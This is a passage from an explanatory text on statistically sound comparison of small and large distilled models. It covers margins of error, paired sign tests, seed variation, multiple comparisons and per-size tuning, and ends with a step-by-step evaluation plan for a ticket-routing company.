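1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 85 percent on 500 test tickets has a 95 percent margin of error of 3.1 points. If two students each scored about 85 percent on separate sets of 500 tickets, the margin for the difference between them would be √2 times as large, or 4.4 points. A 3-point lead for either student could easily be chance.

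As with the router and its teacher, testing both students on the same tickets gives a more precise comparison. If only the larger router is right on 30 tickets and only the smaller one is right on 15, the larger router leads by 3 points, and the margin of error on that lead falls to about 2.6 points.

An exact sign test avoids the approximation. If the two routers were equally good, each of the 45 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15, in either direction, would happen about 3.6 percent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the larger router is better, although the same 3-point difference would have been inconclusive if the scores had been independent.

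Li and Wagle used this test throughout. In one comparison, their method of reading answers from the 4B model beat another method by 3.2 points on average, with 313 wins and 154 losses. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance. By contrast, the 4B model's score on the 231 items of JevBench fell from 81.4 to 80.1 percent after training, a difference of three answers.

A paired test compares two particular trained models. It can't show whether one size is generally better, because another random seed might give a different result. The company should therefore train each size several times. Suppose five runs of the smaller router score 83, 84, 85, 86 and 87 percent, and five runs of the larger one 84, 85, 86, 87 and 88. The averages differ by 1 point, and the standard error of that difference is also 1 point, so the runs don't show which size is better. With only one run of each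 size, the smaller router could have won by 3 points or lost by 5.

An evaluation needs both enough test tickets and enough seeds, because a larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between seeds and extra seeds don't make up for a small test set. Lu and Smith's unstable results suggest that extra runs are needed when labels are noisy.

Small models are also more likely to beat larger ones by chance when researchers make more comparisons. If researchers independently test ten pairs of equally good models at the 5 percent significance level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is about 40 percent. A study with dozens of models and several noise levels will usually contain a few small models that appear to beat larger ones. Such a result is more believable if it recurs with other random seeds and on other tests.

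### Tuning each size fairly

Using the same settings for every size sounds fair, but it can favour one size by accident. The experiment on repeated reasoning traces shows how much this can matter. After 32 epochs, Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-4B by 13 points. With each model at its own best number of epochs, 16 for the 8B and 8 for the 4B, the lead was 8.5 points. Neither figure is wrong, but only the second compares what each student could get from the data. (The smaller model also trained at a higher learning rate.)

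The training method can matter too. On JevBench, Li and Wagle's 4B model scored 80.1 percent with full fine-tuning and 84.0 percent with LoRA. The nine-answer difference may be chance, but it is larger than many of the gaps that studies attribute to model size. Their best LoRA settings also differed between the 4B and 0.6B models. Training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the penalty they chose was 100 times stronger for the 4B model.

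For the router, the company could compare a 1B and an 8B student as follows:

1. Train each size with three learning rates and three numbers of epochs, using the same 8,000 tickets. Both sizes get the same nine combinations, unless the best one is at the edge of the range, in which case the company should extend the search for that size.
2. Choose the best combination for each size on gold-labelled validation tickets. Choosing on the teacher's labels could favour the student that copies its mistakes most closely.
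3. Train each size five times with its chosen settings and different seeds.
4. Test all ten models on the same gold-labelled test tickets, and compare them ticket by ticket as well as on average.

It should also record each student's accuracy before training, with a reasonable prompt, to measure how much training on the tickets improves it. Repeating the comparison with half the tickets would show whether the larger student gains more from extra data. If its lead grows between 4,000 and 8,000 tickets by more than the variation between runs, more labels may be worth buying for that student. If the two students are equally accurate, running the smaller one will save money that could pay staff to correct labels.
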